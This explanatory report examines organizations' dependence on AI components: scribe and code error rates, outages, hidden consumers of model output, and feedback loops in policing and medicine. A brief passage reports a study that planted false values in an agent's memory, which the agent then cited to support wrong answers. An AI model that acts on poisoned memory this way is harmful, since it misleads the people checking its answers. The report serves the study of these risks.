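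Use has since grown much larger. The Permanente Medical Group, a large doctors' organization in northern California, reported in 2025 that 7,260 of its doctors had used AI scribes in about 2.6 million visits over 63 weeks. That total doesn't measure how deeply each doctor relied on a scribe. A randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, comes closer because it recorded the share of visits in which doctors used one. Doctors given Microsoft's scribe used it in 33.5% of visits, and those given Nabla's used it in 29.5%. Nabla's users spent about 10% less time writing notes than a control group, while Microsoft's showed no significant saving. Doctors in both groups still worked without a scribe in about two visits in three, so they were using their fallback every day and would have spent only a little more time on notes if they had lost the scribe.

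The doctors in that trial reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally". Asgari and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the scribe maker Tortus, counted errors directly. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes and judged that 1.47% were invented, which is about one invented sentence for every two or three notes. They judged that 44% of the invented sentences could affect a patient's diagnosis or care if left uncorrected. The 1.47% is an average over several experimental versions of a system, some worse than a company would sell. But when Ontario tested finished products, nearly half fabricated something.

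### AI-written code

Programmers probably pass a larger share of their work through AI than any other profession. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google and Microsoft both disclosed in 2025 that AI wrote over 20% of their new code. Anthropic, which publishes a report on its models' faults with each major release, told *Fortune* in January 2026 that AI wrote 70% to 90% of its code. Within a few weeks, Claude made 3,957 *commits*, or saved sets of changes, and added nearly 500,000 lines to one of the company's public projects, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Liu and colleagues doubt that people can thoroughly review code arriving at that speed.

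Companies don't share a definition of code "written by AI", so their percentages are not comparable. AI-written code is also hard to count from the outside. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI agents. They found 28,154 commits under Claude Code's own account, which is the trace most adoption studies rely on. When they also counted commits with the labels that the agent leaves in commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many. Some other tools leave almost no trace in commits. An organization that searches its own code for only one kind of trace could therefore badly underestimate how much of it came from AI.

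To track faults in AI-written code, Liu and colleagues ran automatic checks on the code just before and just after each of about 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 public repositories. About 9% of commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Another 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security weaknesses. The assistants fixed slightly more existing code smells than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security weaknesses as they fixed.

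At the latest version of each repository, 22.7% of the issues that the researchers could track were still there.

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The oldest group doesn't have the fewest surviving issues, as it should if developers kept steadily clearing old ones. This suggests that developers fix most issues early or not at all, although the groups come from different projects and tools. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 14% of the reported issues were not real. The 22.7% figure also can't show that AI-written code ages worse than other code, because there is no matching figure for human programmers.

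*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared how soon developers modified code written by AI agents and by people, counting changes of any kind, not only bug fixes. It tracked 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to the same 215 repositories. Developers did not modify the agents' lines any sooner than the human ones. Bug fixes accounted for 35.6% of the changes to agent code and 32.5% of the changes to human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) is a little less favorable to AI. It found slightly more follow-up fixes after commits that involved AI, and the code took longer to settle. It also found that developers made fewer such commits in the month before a release, so at least some teams use less AI when stability matters most. Long survival doesn't necessarily mean that code works well, because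 developers also leave code alone when they are afraid to change it.

Unlike sepsis alerts, code remains after the model is gone. A company that lost its coding assistant would keep the code the assistant had written, and its programs would still run. New work would be slower, and if no employee had read the old code closely, the company might also lose the easiest way to repair it. The share of code written by AI therefore measures past use, and a team with a high share could still cope well without the assistant if its programmers understood the code they had accepted.

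### What outages reveal

An outage removes a component without warning, so it is a small test of how well work continues without it. Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting website Downdetector, analyzed 3.72 million US user reports from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026 about four AI services and two cloud providers. It counted a disruption day whenever a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two.

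That increase does not mean that the services became eight times less reliable. Ookla calculated each service's median over the whole period, and Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025. Those quiet months lowered its median, so a later day could pass the threshold partly because Claude had far more users by then. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports, including about 68,000 on December 2, 2025. But it also draws many reports on ordinary days, so a similar number of complaints is less likely to count as a disruption for ChatGPT than for Claude.

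Complaints show that many people noticed an interruption and cared enough to report it, but not how much harm the interruption did. A student's complaint counts the same as a hospital's. A firm whose staff calmly switch to another model may file no complaint, and a firm whose model runs overnight with nobody watching may not file one either, though the second firm could be more dependent on its model.

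An organization can learn much more from its own records of the same outage. It can compare the work it finished during those hours with the same hours in a normal week, and check whether it caught up afterwards. Suppose the insurer's model fails for four hours, half a working day. About 250 claims pile up, the model sorts them when it returns, and no claim misses the three-day limit. The insurer would learn that it can manage without the model for four hours, but very little about a permanent withdrawal, in which the model never returns to clear the backlog and somebody has to build or buy a replacement.

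### From release to independent testing

In these cases, independent evidence from real use mostly appeared one and a half to three and a half years after release, often when the component was already widespread.

| Component | Release | Extent of use | Independent test | Time from release to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, original | 2018 | Hundreds of hospitals by 2021 | June 2021 | About 3 years |
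| Epic sepsis model, new version | August 2022 | 731 hospitals by August 2025 | One emergency-care study in 2025; four health systems in February 2026 | About 3 to 3.5 years |
| Whisper | September 2022 | 30,000 clinicians by October 2024, through Nabla | February 2024 | About 1.5 years |
| AI coding assistants | June 2021 (preview of GitHub Copilot) | Over 1.1 million public repositories in 2024–25 | August 2021 in the laboratory; March 2026 for the survival of defects | 2 months; nearly 5 years |

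The delay depends on what the test has to measure, as with coding assistants. Pearce and colleagues needed only weeks to test Copilot on security-sensitive tasks and find weaknesses in about 40% of its programs. Researchers could measure how long defects survive only after the code had been in use for a while. Early evidence doesn't necessarily slow adoption. Eight months after *Careless Whisper* first appeared, the Associated Press counted 30,000 clinicians using the Whisper-based product.

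The table's four cases are too few for a precise average, and they are not a random sample. Most of these components became well known because researchers found something wrong with them. A model that spread just as fast but worked well would attract less attention, so the cases probably make widely used components look worse than they are. They may also make independent testing look quicker than it is, because a component that outsiders haven't tested can't appear in the table, even after years of use. Such components may be common in medicine. Wong and colleagues point out that health systems often install prediction tools without testing them on their own patients.

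## Tracing who uses a model's output

If the insurer's sorting model stopped, the insurer could count the claims that piled up. But it might not know that the staffing office reads the model's output every night to plan the next day's shifts, or that a fraud model uses the department chosen by the sorting model as one of its inputs. The outage would disrupt both, so an estimate of dependence that leaves them out is too low.

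*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers (2015), describes how such ties form. The engineers had found machine-learning systems fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. The paper reports engineering experience but no measurements, so readers learn what to look for but not how often it occurs.

### How other systems become tied to a model

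*Entanglement* means that the effect of each input on a model's output depends on the other inputs used in training. Suppose the insurer's fraud model uses both a customer's age and the number of years they have held a policy. The two overlap, since long-standing customers are rarely young. If the insurer drops age and retrains the model, years held will count for more, and some claims will get different scores although nothing about them has changed. Sculley and colleagues call this the "changing anything changes everything" principle, and apply it to training settings and the choice of data too.

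Models whose outputs are combined can also be entangled. Suppose the insurer averages two models' estimates of repair costs, one of which is always $100 too high and the other $100 too low. The average is right. If an engineer fixes the first model, the average becomes $50 too low.

A *correction cascade* starts when a team needs slightly different answers from those an existing model gives, and trains a second model to adjust the first one's output. Suppose the sorting model keeps sending claims for hail-damaged roofs to the vehicle department, and staff there add a small model that learns to pass hail claims on to the home department. If the supplier later fixes the fault, the hail claims that still reach the vehicle department will be for dented cars, and the second model will wrongly send them to the home department. Adding further corrections can lead to what the paper calls an "improvement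 deadlock", where making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse. To avoid this, a team can teach the original model to tell the cases apart, or pay for a separate model.

An *undeclared consumer* is a system or team that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. The insurer's staffing office became one without meaning any harm, because the shared file where the sorting model writes its results was the easiest place to find the number of claims per department. Sculley and colleagues point out that engineers with a deadline will generally use the most convenient data available unless something stops them. The owners can't warn these users of a change, and may not notice a feedback loop that runs through them.

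An *unstable data dependency* arises when a system takes input from a source that changes over time, such as a model that its owners retrain every month or a table that another team edits. Even an input that hardly matters can do damage when it changes. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to a model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still relied on them for some products.

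*Glue code* converts data into the form a model needs and converts the model's output into the form the rest of the system needs. The insurer's glue code might turn a scanned claim form into plain text, and then turn the model's reply, "Motor", into department number 7. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system may be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, though they give no data for this. Glue code tends to fit the peculiarities of one model or software package, so an organization may have to rewrite much of it just to test an alternative.

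### When a correction does harm

These ties make a component hard to remove and also hard to improve. Sculley and colleagues describe a score that has been wrong in a consistent way for some time, so the model using it has adapted to the error. If the score's owners then correct it without telling anyone, the correction causes a fault.

The insurer could run into this with its fraud score. A score is *calibrated* if it matches the true rate, so that 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 are fraudulent. The insurer's score isn't calibrated, because only 60% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are fraudulent. The payments system holds any claim that scores above 0.7, so it holds all of these.

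Suppose there are 200 such claims a month, of which 120 are fraudulent. The fraud team corrects the score, all 200 now have a score of 0.6, and the payments system releases them all. If the average claim is $3,000, making the score more accurate causes the insurer to pay $360,000 a month on fraudulent claims.

The fraud team's own tests would probably not reveal the problem. The correction improves the model's calibration, and if it leaves the claims in the same order of suspicion, the AUC does not change. The new score is then at least as good as the old one on every measure the team checks.

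Whether releasing the claims is a mistake depends on why somebody chose 0.7. The payments staff may have found by trial and error that 0.7 caught roughly the right claims. In that case they need a new threshold, equal to the corrected score for claims that used to score 0.7. But the insurer may have a policy of holding a claim only if it is more than 70% likely to be fraudulent. In that case the old score caused 200 claims a month to be held against the policy, 80 of them honest, and the correction fixes this. The number alone doesn't show which reason is the right one, and the person who typed it into the payments code may have left.

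Retraining the systems that use a model doesn't always solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Fixes That Fail*, using software of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model estimated distances by comparing pictures from two cameras, and other models used its output to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the distance model with a version that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28 on their measure) and retrained the detectors to suit it. They did this with two detector designs. Higher scores in the table mean better detection.

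| Detector | Score with the original distance model | Score with the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first design | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, second design | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The improved model was more accurate at close range but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. Distance doesn't explain the drop for pedestrians, because the test included only people within 20 meters. Wu and colleagues traced that drop to the training data, which also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained the first design on nearby pedestrians only, the improved distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. Most of the losses are small and all come from a single dataset, so the experiment shows that an improvement can backfire, but not how often. One remedy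 the researchers suggest is to calibrate a model's output so that a score of 0.8 means the same thing from one version to the next.

An owner who wants to fix a known error therefore has to include the cost of checking every system that uses the output. If a new version of the sorting model halved its error rate to 2%, the insurer would save 200 × $40 = $8,000 a month. If retesting and adjusting each system that uses the output costs $5,000, the improvement pays for itself in just under four months with six systems, but takes more than a year with twenty. With twenty, the insurer might reasonably leave the error alone. A safeguard that changes the model's output has the same retesting and adjustment costs, even if it mostly benefits claimants. The insurer can't calculate these costs unless it knows how many systems use the output.

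### What researchers have measured since 2015

Researchers mostly measure *self-admitted technical debt*, meaning comments in which programmers concede that their code needs more work, such as "TODO: fix this properly". They use software to find and count these comments in public projects. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026) summarizes a study in which O'Brien and colleagues collected 68,820 such comments from 2,641 machine-learning projects and sorted them into 23 types. Debt from data dependencies was the most common, which fits what Sculley and colleagues had described at Google.

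Bhatia and colleagues found that comments admitting technical debt were twice as common in 318 machine-learning projects as in 318 others. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) repeated the comparison with 159 projects of each kind and added 159 built on large language models.

| | Language-model projects | Other machine learning | Other software |
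|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time until removal | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Share of debt comments later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Files whose first debt comment was later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The machine-learning projects now had only 1.27 times as many debt comments as ordinary software, and even that difference is uncertain. The researchers read 377 of the comments from language-model projects and found that 44% were not about debt. Removing that share would lower the 3.95% to about 2.2%. They did not check the other two groups this way, so errors by the software that found the comments may explain part of the difference between groups.

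Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude from the last row that the earliest shortcut in a file becomes nearly permanent. That would matter a great deal to an organization deciding when to clean up. But their totals imply that programmers in language-model projects removed about 4% of first comments and over 80% of later ones. The gap is so wide that I want to know whether both counts define removal the same way.

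Comments like these record only the debt that programmers know about and bother to write down. A model's owners can't write a comment about an undeclared consumer, because they don't know it exists. An organization that finds few such comments in its code has therefore learned very little about who uses its models.

*A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies of debt from inefficient algorithms, which make a system slow, hard to scale or less accurate. It describes nine warning signs and cites an earlier count in which this kind of debt made up 5.6% to 20.7% of the self-admitted debt in seven deep learning frameworks. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and lists 31 types of debt, which it links to 6 safety concerns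 and 12 security concerns. It counts undeclared consumers among the debts that make a system less trustworthy if nobody manages them. The list classifies the debts researchers have studied, but doesn't show how many of them a typical organization has or what they cost.

Tukur and colleagues also propose a framework that matches types of debt to risks and to 34 guidelines. Like the "stochastic tax" model of Hydari and colleagues, it organizes information that somebody still has to collect. Hydari and colleagues score an AI agent between 0 and 1 on each of six kinds of debt, including stale memory and close ties to one supplier. In their equations, new debt grows with the pressure to make changes and with the share of changes that are quick patches, and good governance slows it. Converting the scores into money requires the organization's own estimates of repair costs. A team could use such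 scores to follow one system over time, but they would be a poor basis for comparing two companies.

### Prompts, saved output and agents

In software built on a language model, some of the glue code is a *prompt*, the written instructions sent to the model with each request. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) searched 93,142 program files that use language models and found 6,042 comments in which programmers admitted technical debt. They read 998 of these. Prompts accounted for 6.6%, more than any other type of debt specific to language models, with comments such as "TODO: refine the prompt template". All the types specific to language models made up about 18%, so most of the debt was ordinary technical debt. The files date from January 2024 or earlier, before agents were widely used.

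Programmers may well overlook most prompt debt. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) argues that prompts fill up with phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, and come to depend on one version of a model. Teams also have a reason not to test prompts, because every test requires more paid calls to the model, while ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to repeat. Dingler argues this without measuring it, but cites a public case of what an untested change can do. In May 2025 an unreviewed edit to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring a review of every change.

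A prompt that nobody has edited can also stop working well when the model behind it changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of several models on grading how well a passage answers a search query, and compared their grades with human grades. With one prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. Around 28% of judgments went from right to wrong. The paper describes this as a share of the older model's correct judgments, but it must be a share of all judgments, since agreement could not otherwise have fallen by 20 points.

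An average can also hide such losses. With a second, more structured prompt, the same upgrade raised agreement slightly, yet 11.5% of judgments went from right to wrong. Small updates caused fewer of these errors. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of judgments went wrong with the first prompt. Going back a version also introduced errors: 21.8% of judgments went wrong on the return from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3, compared with 6.7% on the upgrade.

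Prompts vary a lot in how closely they fit one model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used software to improve prompts for solving chess puzzles, then tried each prompt on other models. The transferred prompts helped in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model worsened results on five of the seven other models. However, *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a move from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite in which the old prompt worked "surprisingly well" and attempts to adapt it produced nothing clearly better.

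Language models also produce text that people and programs keep. A claims handler might paste a model's summary into a customer's file, which another model reads two years later. Agents deliberately save notes, which engineers call *memory*, for later tasks. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models take notes on 48 invented histories and then answer questions from their own notes and from each other's. One model scored 9.9 points higher with the other's notes than with its own, while the other scored 13.3 points lower. When the models stored facts in a fixed format instead, exchanging those facts made almost no difference to the scores.

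The damage was hard to repair without the original history. The researchers tried to restore a model to 90% of the accuracy it had with notes of its own. They failed in all 48 cases when they worked only from the inherited notes. With the original history, they succeeded in 34 of 48 when moving in one of the two directions. The models were small and the data artificial, but the same difficulty should arise more widely because a model can't recover a fact that the notes left out.

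Errors in an agent's memory can persist. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false values in an agent's memory, and 80% were still there at the end of the conversation. The agent cited the false record in 97% of its wrong answers, so a person checking those answers would have found a source that seemed to support them. Memory that was once correct can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models with four ways of storing experience, and in every case much of the benefit of valid experience disappeared once that experience went out of date. The more often agents had used a tool, the more they relied on their memory of it.

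A model's users are harder to identify when agents call other agents. Suppose a claims handler asks an assistant agent whether to pay a claim. The assistant calls a payments agent, which queries the fraud model. The fraud model's log records the payments agent's request, but not the claims handler's involvement or the fact that the answer ended up in a letter to the claimant.

Errors can also travel along such a chain. In an experiment in *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a model kept a running account, seeing at each step only the summary it had saved at the previous one. A single wrong subtotal planted at the start spread to later steps, while the same chain produced no errors without it. Keeping the original figures in the summary let the model correct itself, but only while they fitted into the space allowed. All of this evidence comes from laboratory tests. In June 2026, *Watts and Debts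 of Agentic Frameworks* reported no known study of self-admitted debt in agent systems, and its own plan for one had only just been registered.

### Four steps for finding the users

The easiest place to start is the *access logs*, the records of which accounts called the model or opened the files that hold its output. The insurer would list every account that did either in the past year, since a shorter period could leave out a program that runs only for the annual report. The logs don't show anyone who works from a copy, and teams that share an account appear as one user. Dingler recommends recording the full input and output of every call, which makes tracing much easier, but at an insurer this creates a privacy risk because the records would contain claimants' medical details.

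Next, the insurer finds a named owner for each use, someone who can say what the output is for, which thresholds depend on it, and what would happen if it stopped. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions and formal service agreements, which make it harder to become a user without telling anyone. They also describe a tool at Google that let engineers label data sources and then checked the labels automatically, so that the engineers could trace every dependency. Without such a tool, the insurer has to ask each owner who uses the output that owner produces, then ask those users the same question, until nobody names anyone new. This step misses people who don't realize that their figures come from a model. If registration is slow or staff fear losing access, they may also quietly make their own copies and become harder to find.

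The third step is to *version the output*, labeling each result with the model and prompt that produced it. The fraud team could then publish the corrected score beside the old one instead of replacing it. The payments system would keep reading the old score until its owner had chosen a new threshold, and the access logs would show who had yet to switch. Labels don't help when someone pastes text into a document without them, or when an outside supplier changes its model unannounced. Sculley and colleagues warn that old versions go stale and that keeping several costs money. A more serious risk is that everyone who stays on the old version keeps its known errors. If the change is for safety, the insurer should set a date after which nobody can use the old version.

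The last step is to tell all staff when the output will be unavailable, switch it off for an hour, and see what fails and who complains. System administrators sometimes call this a scream test. Sculley and colleagues don't propose it, and it is more a practical habit than a tested method. An hour's stop would delay about 60 of the insurer's claims, which is harmless with a three-day limit. The greater danger is a system that reacts badly to a missing value. A payments system that gets no fraud score might hold every claim, or pay every claim. The insurer should test for this on a copy of the system first, and have someone ready to restore the output within minutes. In a hospital, where a missing alert could injure a patient, staff should practice on a copy and leave the live system running.

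A short shut-off can also miss programs that depend on the score, because some carry on with the last value they saved. Known users will have prepared for the announced hour, so the test reveals little about how they would cope with a sudden failure. Programs that run rarely are the hardest to detect. If a program reads the score at a single moment each month, an hour's stop at a random time has about a 1 in 720 chance of interrupting it. The insurer can improve those odds by using the versions from the previous step and switching off only the old score for a whole month, while the corrected one stays available. Any program that still needs the old score will then fail the next time it requests it, and the insurer can restore the score for that program alone while its owner makes the change.

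## Testing whether a model shapes the data that judge it

Once the insurer has found every user of its sorting model, it must then decide whether it can trust its record of the model's errors. The insurer counts an error when a department sends a claim back. But staff in the vehicle department may find it quicker to settle a misrouted claim for a broken window than to return it, and the file will then list "vehicle" as the department that handled it. Anyone who compares the model's choice with the file will conclude that the model was right.

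This is a *feedback loop*, a process in which a model's output changes the data later used to train or assess it. Suppose the model still misroutes 400 of the 10,000 claims a month, and the departments keep half of those. The insurer records 200 errors, a rate of 2%, which is the same as the clerks' old rate. If the insurer then tested a rival model that never makes a mistake on the same files, its answers would differ from the recorded ones on the 200 claims that the wrong department kept. The rival would also appear to be wrong 2% of the time, so the insurer would see no reason to switch.

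### Direct and hidden loops

Sculley and colleagues call a loop *direct* when a model influences the selection of its own future training data. The insurer's fraud model creates a direct loop if investigators examine only the claims it holds. They never find out which paid claims were fraudulent, so a model trained on their findings can't learn about the kinds of fraud that the first one missed. In theory, the right remedy is a *bandit algorithm*, which sometimes tries an option that looks inferior in order to learn from the result, but such algorithms don't always work with the number of options in a real system. Sculley and colleagues suggest making some decisions at random, or keeping the model from influencing part of the data.

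In a *hidden* loop, two systems influence each other through the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them, so improving one changes what people click on in the other. The systems can belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' models react to each other's trades. Undeclared consumers can also create hidden loops. If the insurer's staffing office gives the vehicle department more people because the model sends it many claims, those people will have time to settle stray claims, so fewer errors will come back. Loops of either kind are harder to notice when they develop gradually, for example because the owners rarely update the model.

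*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops in which earlier predictions affect the data a model learns from, such as which cases enter the record, from those in which a decision changes the outcome itself. Weather forecasts largely avoid both problems, since a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

### Predictive policing

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records list 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. A model sends every patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, so officers record ten incidents a day in the first district and none in the second. After 10 days the first district has 160 of the 200 recorded incidents, or 80%. After 50 days it has 560 of 600, or 93%. All of these records are true, and officers find crime where the model sends them. Dividing the patrols 60 to 40 wouldn't correct the record either,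 because officers would then record six incidents a day in the first district and four in the second, keeping the first district's share at 60%.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested for this effect with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, yet two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a maker of policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

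This shows only that the algorithm reproduced a bias already in the records. To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to its data. The gap between its forecasts for targeted and untargeted areas then widened over time. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds to critics of the study's drug-use estimates that this second result doesn't depend on those estimates, since even representative records would become unrepresentative. The result does depend on the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac chose. The Markup (2021) notes that the study didn't use predictions PredPol had given to a police force, and that few independent studies exist because companies have not released their data.

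*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two districts. Each day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes in. When crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on chance and on the starting mix. An urn that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones will end up between about 50% and 70% red in 95% of cases, and further patrolling won't move it to the true 50%. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the district with the higher rate. Crimes that residents report enter the record whether or not an officer is nearby, so they reduce the distortion, but they don't remove it.

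Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding records in proportion to patrols. If officers spend 90% of their time in one district and 10% in another with equal crime, they might record nine incidents a day in the first and one in the second. Discarding 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's leaves an average of 0.9 a day in each. A police force could do this without altering its software, by filtering the records before entering them. In a simulation based on Oakland's two busiest districts, estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. The urn model eventually sent all patrols there without the correction, but settled near 56.7% with it.

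The correction has no data to adjust if a district gets no patrols, as in the example of the 60 and 40 incidents. It also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues concede that it might fail if they don't, and there is good evidence that crime records are skewed by area and type of crime.

### Repeated retraining

When a model loses accuracy, its owners usually retrain it on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked what happens if the old model has shaped that data. They call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that considers an applicant risky will charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

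Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from one fixed distribution, so the pattern of cases and outcomes stays the same whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues instead use a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model's parameters θ. Retraining then chooses the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous ones. A model is at a *stable point* if it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model.

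*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk of illness is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose a hospital has many such patients, and its doctors give full treatment at a risk score of 50%, none at 10%, and a proportionate amount in between. The first model, trained before doctors acted on any scores, gives these patients a score of 50%. Doctors treat them all fully and only 10% fall ill, so the retrained model gives a score of 10%. Doctors then treat nobody, 50% fall ill, and the next retraining returns the score to 50%. If treatment lowered the risk only to 30%, the swings would get smaller with each retraining.

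| | Score with the strong treatment | Score with the weak treatment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 retraining | 10% | 30% |
| After 2 | 50% | 40% |
| After 3 | 10% | 35% |
| After 4 | 50% | 37.5% |
| In the long run | keeps alternating | 36.7% |

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

**ε < γ / β, or sensitivity < strong convexity ÷ smoothness**

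*Sensitivity* (ε) is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two terms describe the *loss*, the error that training tries to minimize, which is like a bowl with the best parameters at the bottom. *Strong convexity* (γ) is how much the bowl curves upward where it is flattest. The flatter the bowl, the further a small tilt can move its lowest point. *Smoothness* (β) limits how much the slope can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

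The hospital's score is a single number, so if the hospital measures error as the squared difference between score and outcome, γ and β are both 2, and the sensitivity has to be below 1. With the strong treatment, each extra point on the score lowers the share of patients who fall ill by one point, so the sensitivity is 1 and the score never settles. With the weak treatment, the sensitivity is 0.5, and the distance to the stable point halves with each retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that retraining has no guarantee of converging if the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth, or if the data are too sensitive. It may still converge by luck. An organization will seldom know its sensitivity in advance, because measuring it requires changing the model and observing how the data change.

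A stable model need not be a good one. With the strong treatment, the stable score is 30%. Doctors who see it give half the treatment, 30% of patients fall ill, and the score is perfectly accurate. If the hospital had kept its original score of 50%, only 10% would have fallen ill, but the score would have looked badly wrong when checked against the results. A stable model can also predict poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the largest error of all, once its effect on the data is included. Perdomo and colleagues found, though, that for suitable losses stable models are close to the best ones when predictions shift the data only a little, so the danger is greatest where predictions have the most influence.

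### Medical predictions

A successful medical warning can later look like a mistake. If a model predicts a death and doctors prevent it, the hospital's records will show a patient with dangerous signs who survived. A model retrained on such records learns to underestimate the danger of those signs.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated how acting on a model's warnings changes the data used to retrain it. Using the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients in New York and Boston, they trained a model to predict deaths, changed some of the deaths it had predicted into survivals, retrained it, and repeated this over ten periods. Each time, they set the alarm to catch 90% of deaths. When 5% of correct warnings saved a life, one retraining cut the share of survivors who caused no false alarm from 44% to 27%.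 The average fall across all retrainings was smaller, from 60% to 48%. They also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly classed as safe came to harm because staff paid them less attention, so successful warnings may not explain the whole decline. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), concludes that no way of updating models seems to work in every situation.

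Conversely, a harmful model can go on looking accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors because they have the worst prospects. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

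An invented example shows how this affects AUC, the usual measure of accuracy. Suppose half of the patients have slow tumors and half have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast group drops to 30%. The gap in survival between the groups is now wider, so the AUC rises to 0.70. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

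Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration. By the same logic, a falling AUC may mean that a model is saving lives, in which case a hospital would be wrong to withdraw it. The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. They show that accuracy can mislead, but not how often it does in real hospitals.

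There is little evidence from live systems. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months and found that the systems' behavior changed even though nobody had altered the models, their inputs or their thresholds. Feedback could have caused this, but so could a change in the patients or in how staff entered data.

### Why loops increase dependence

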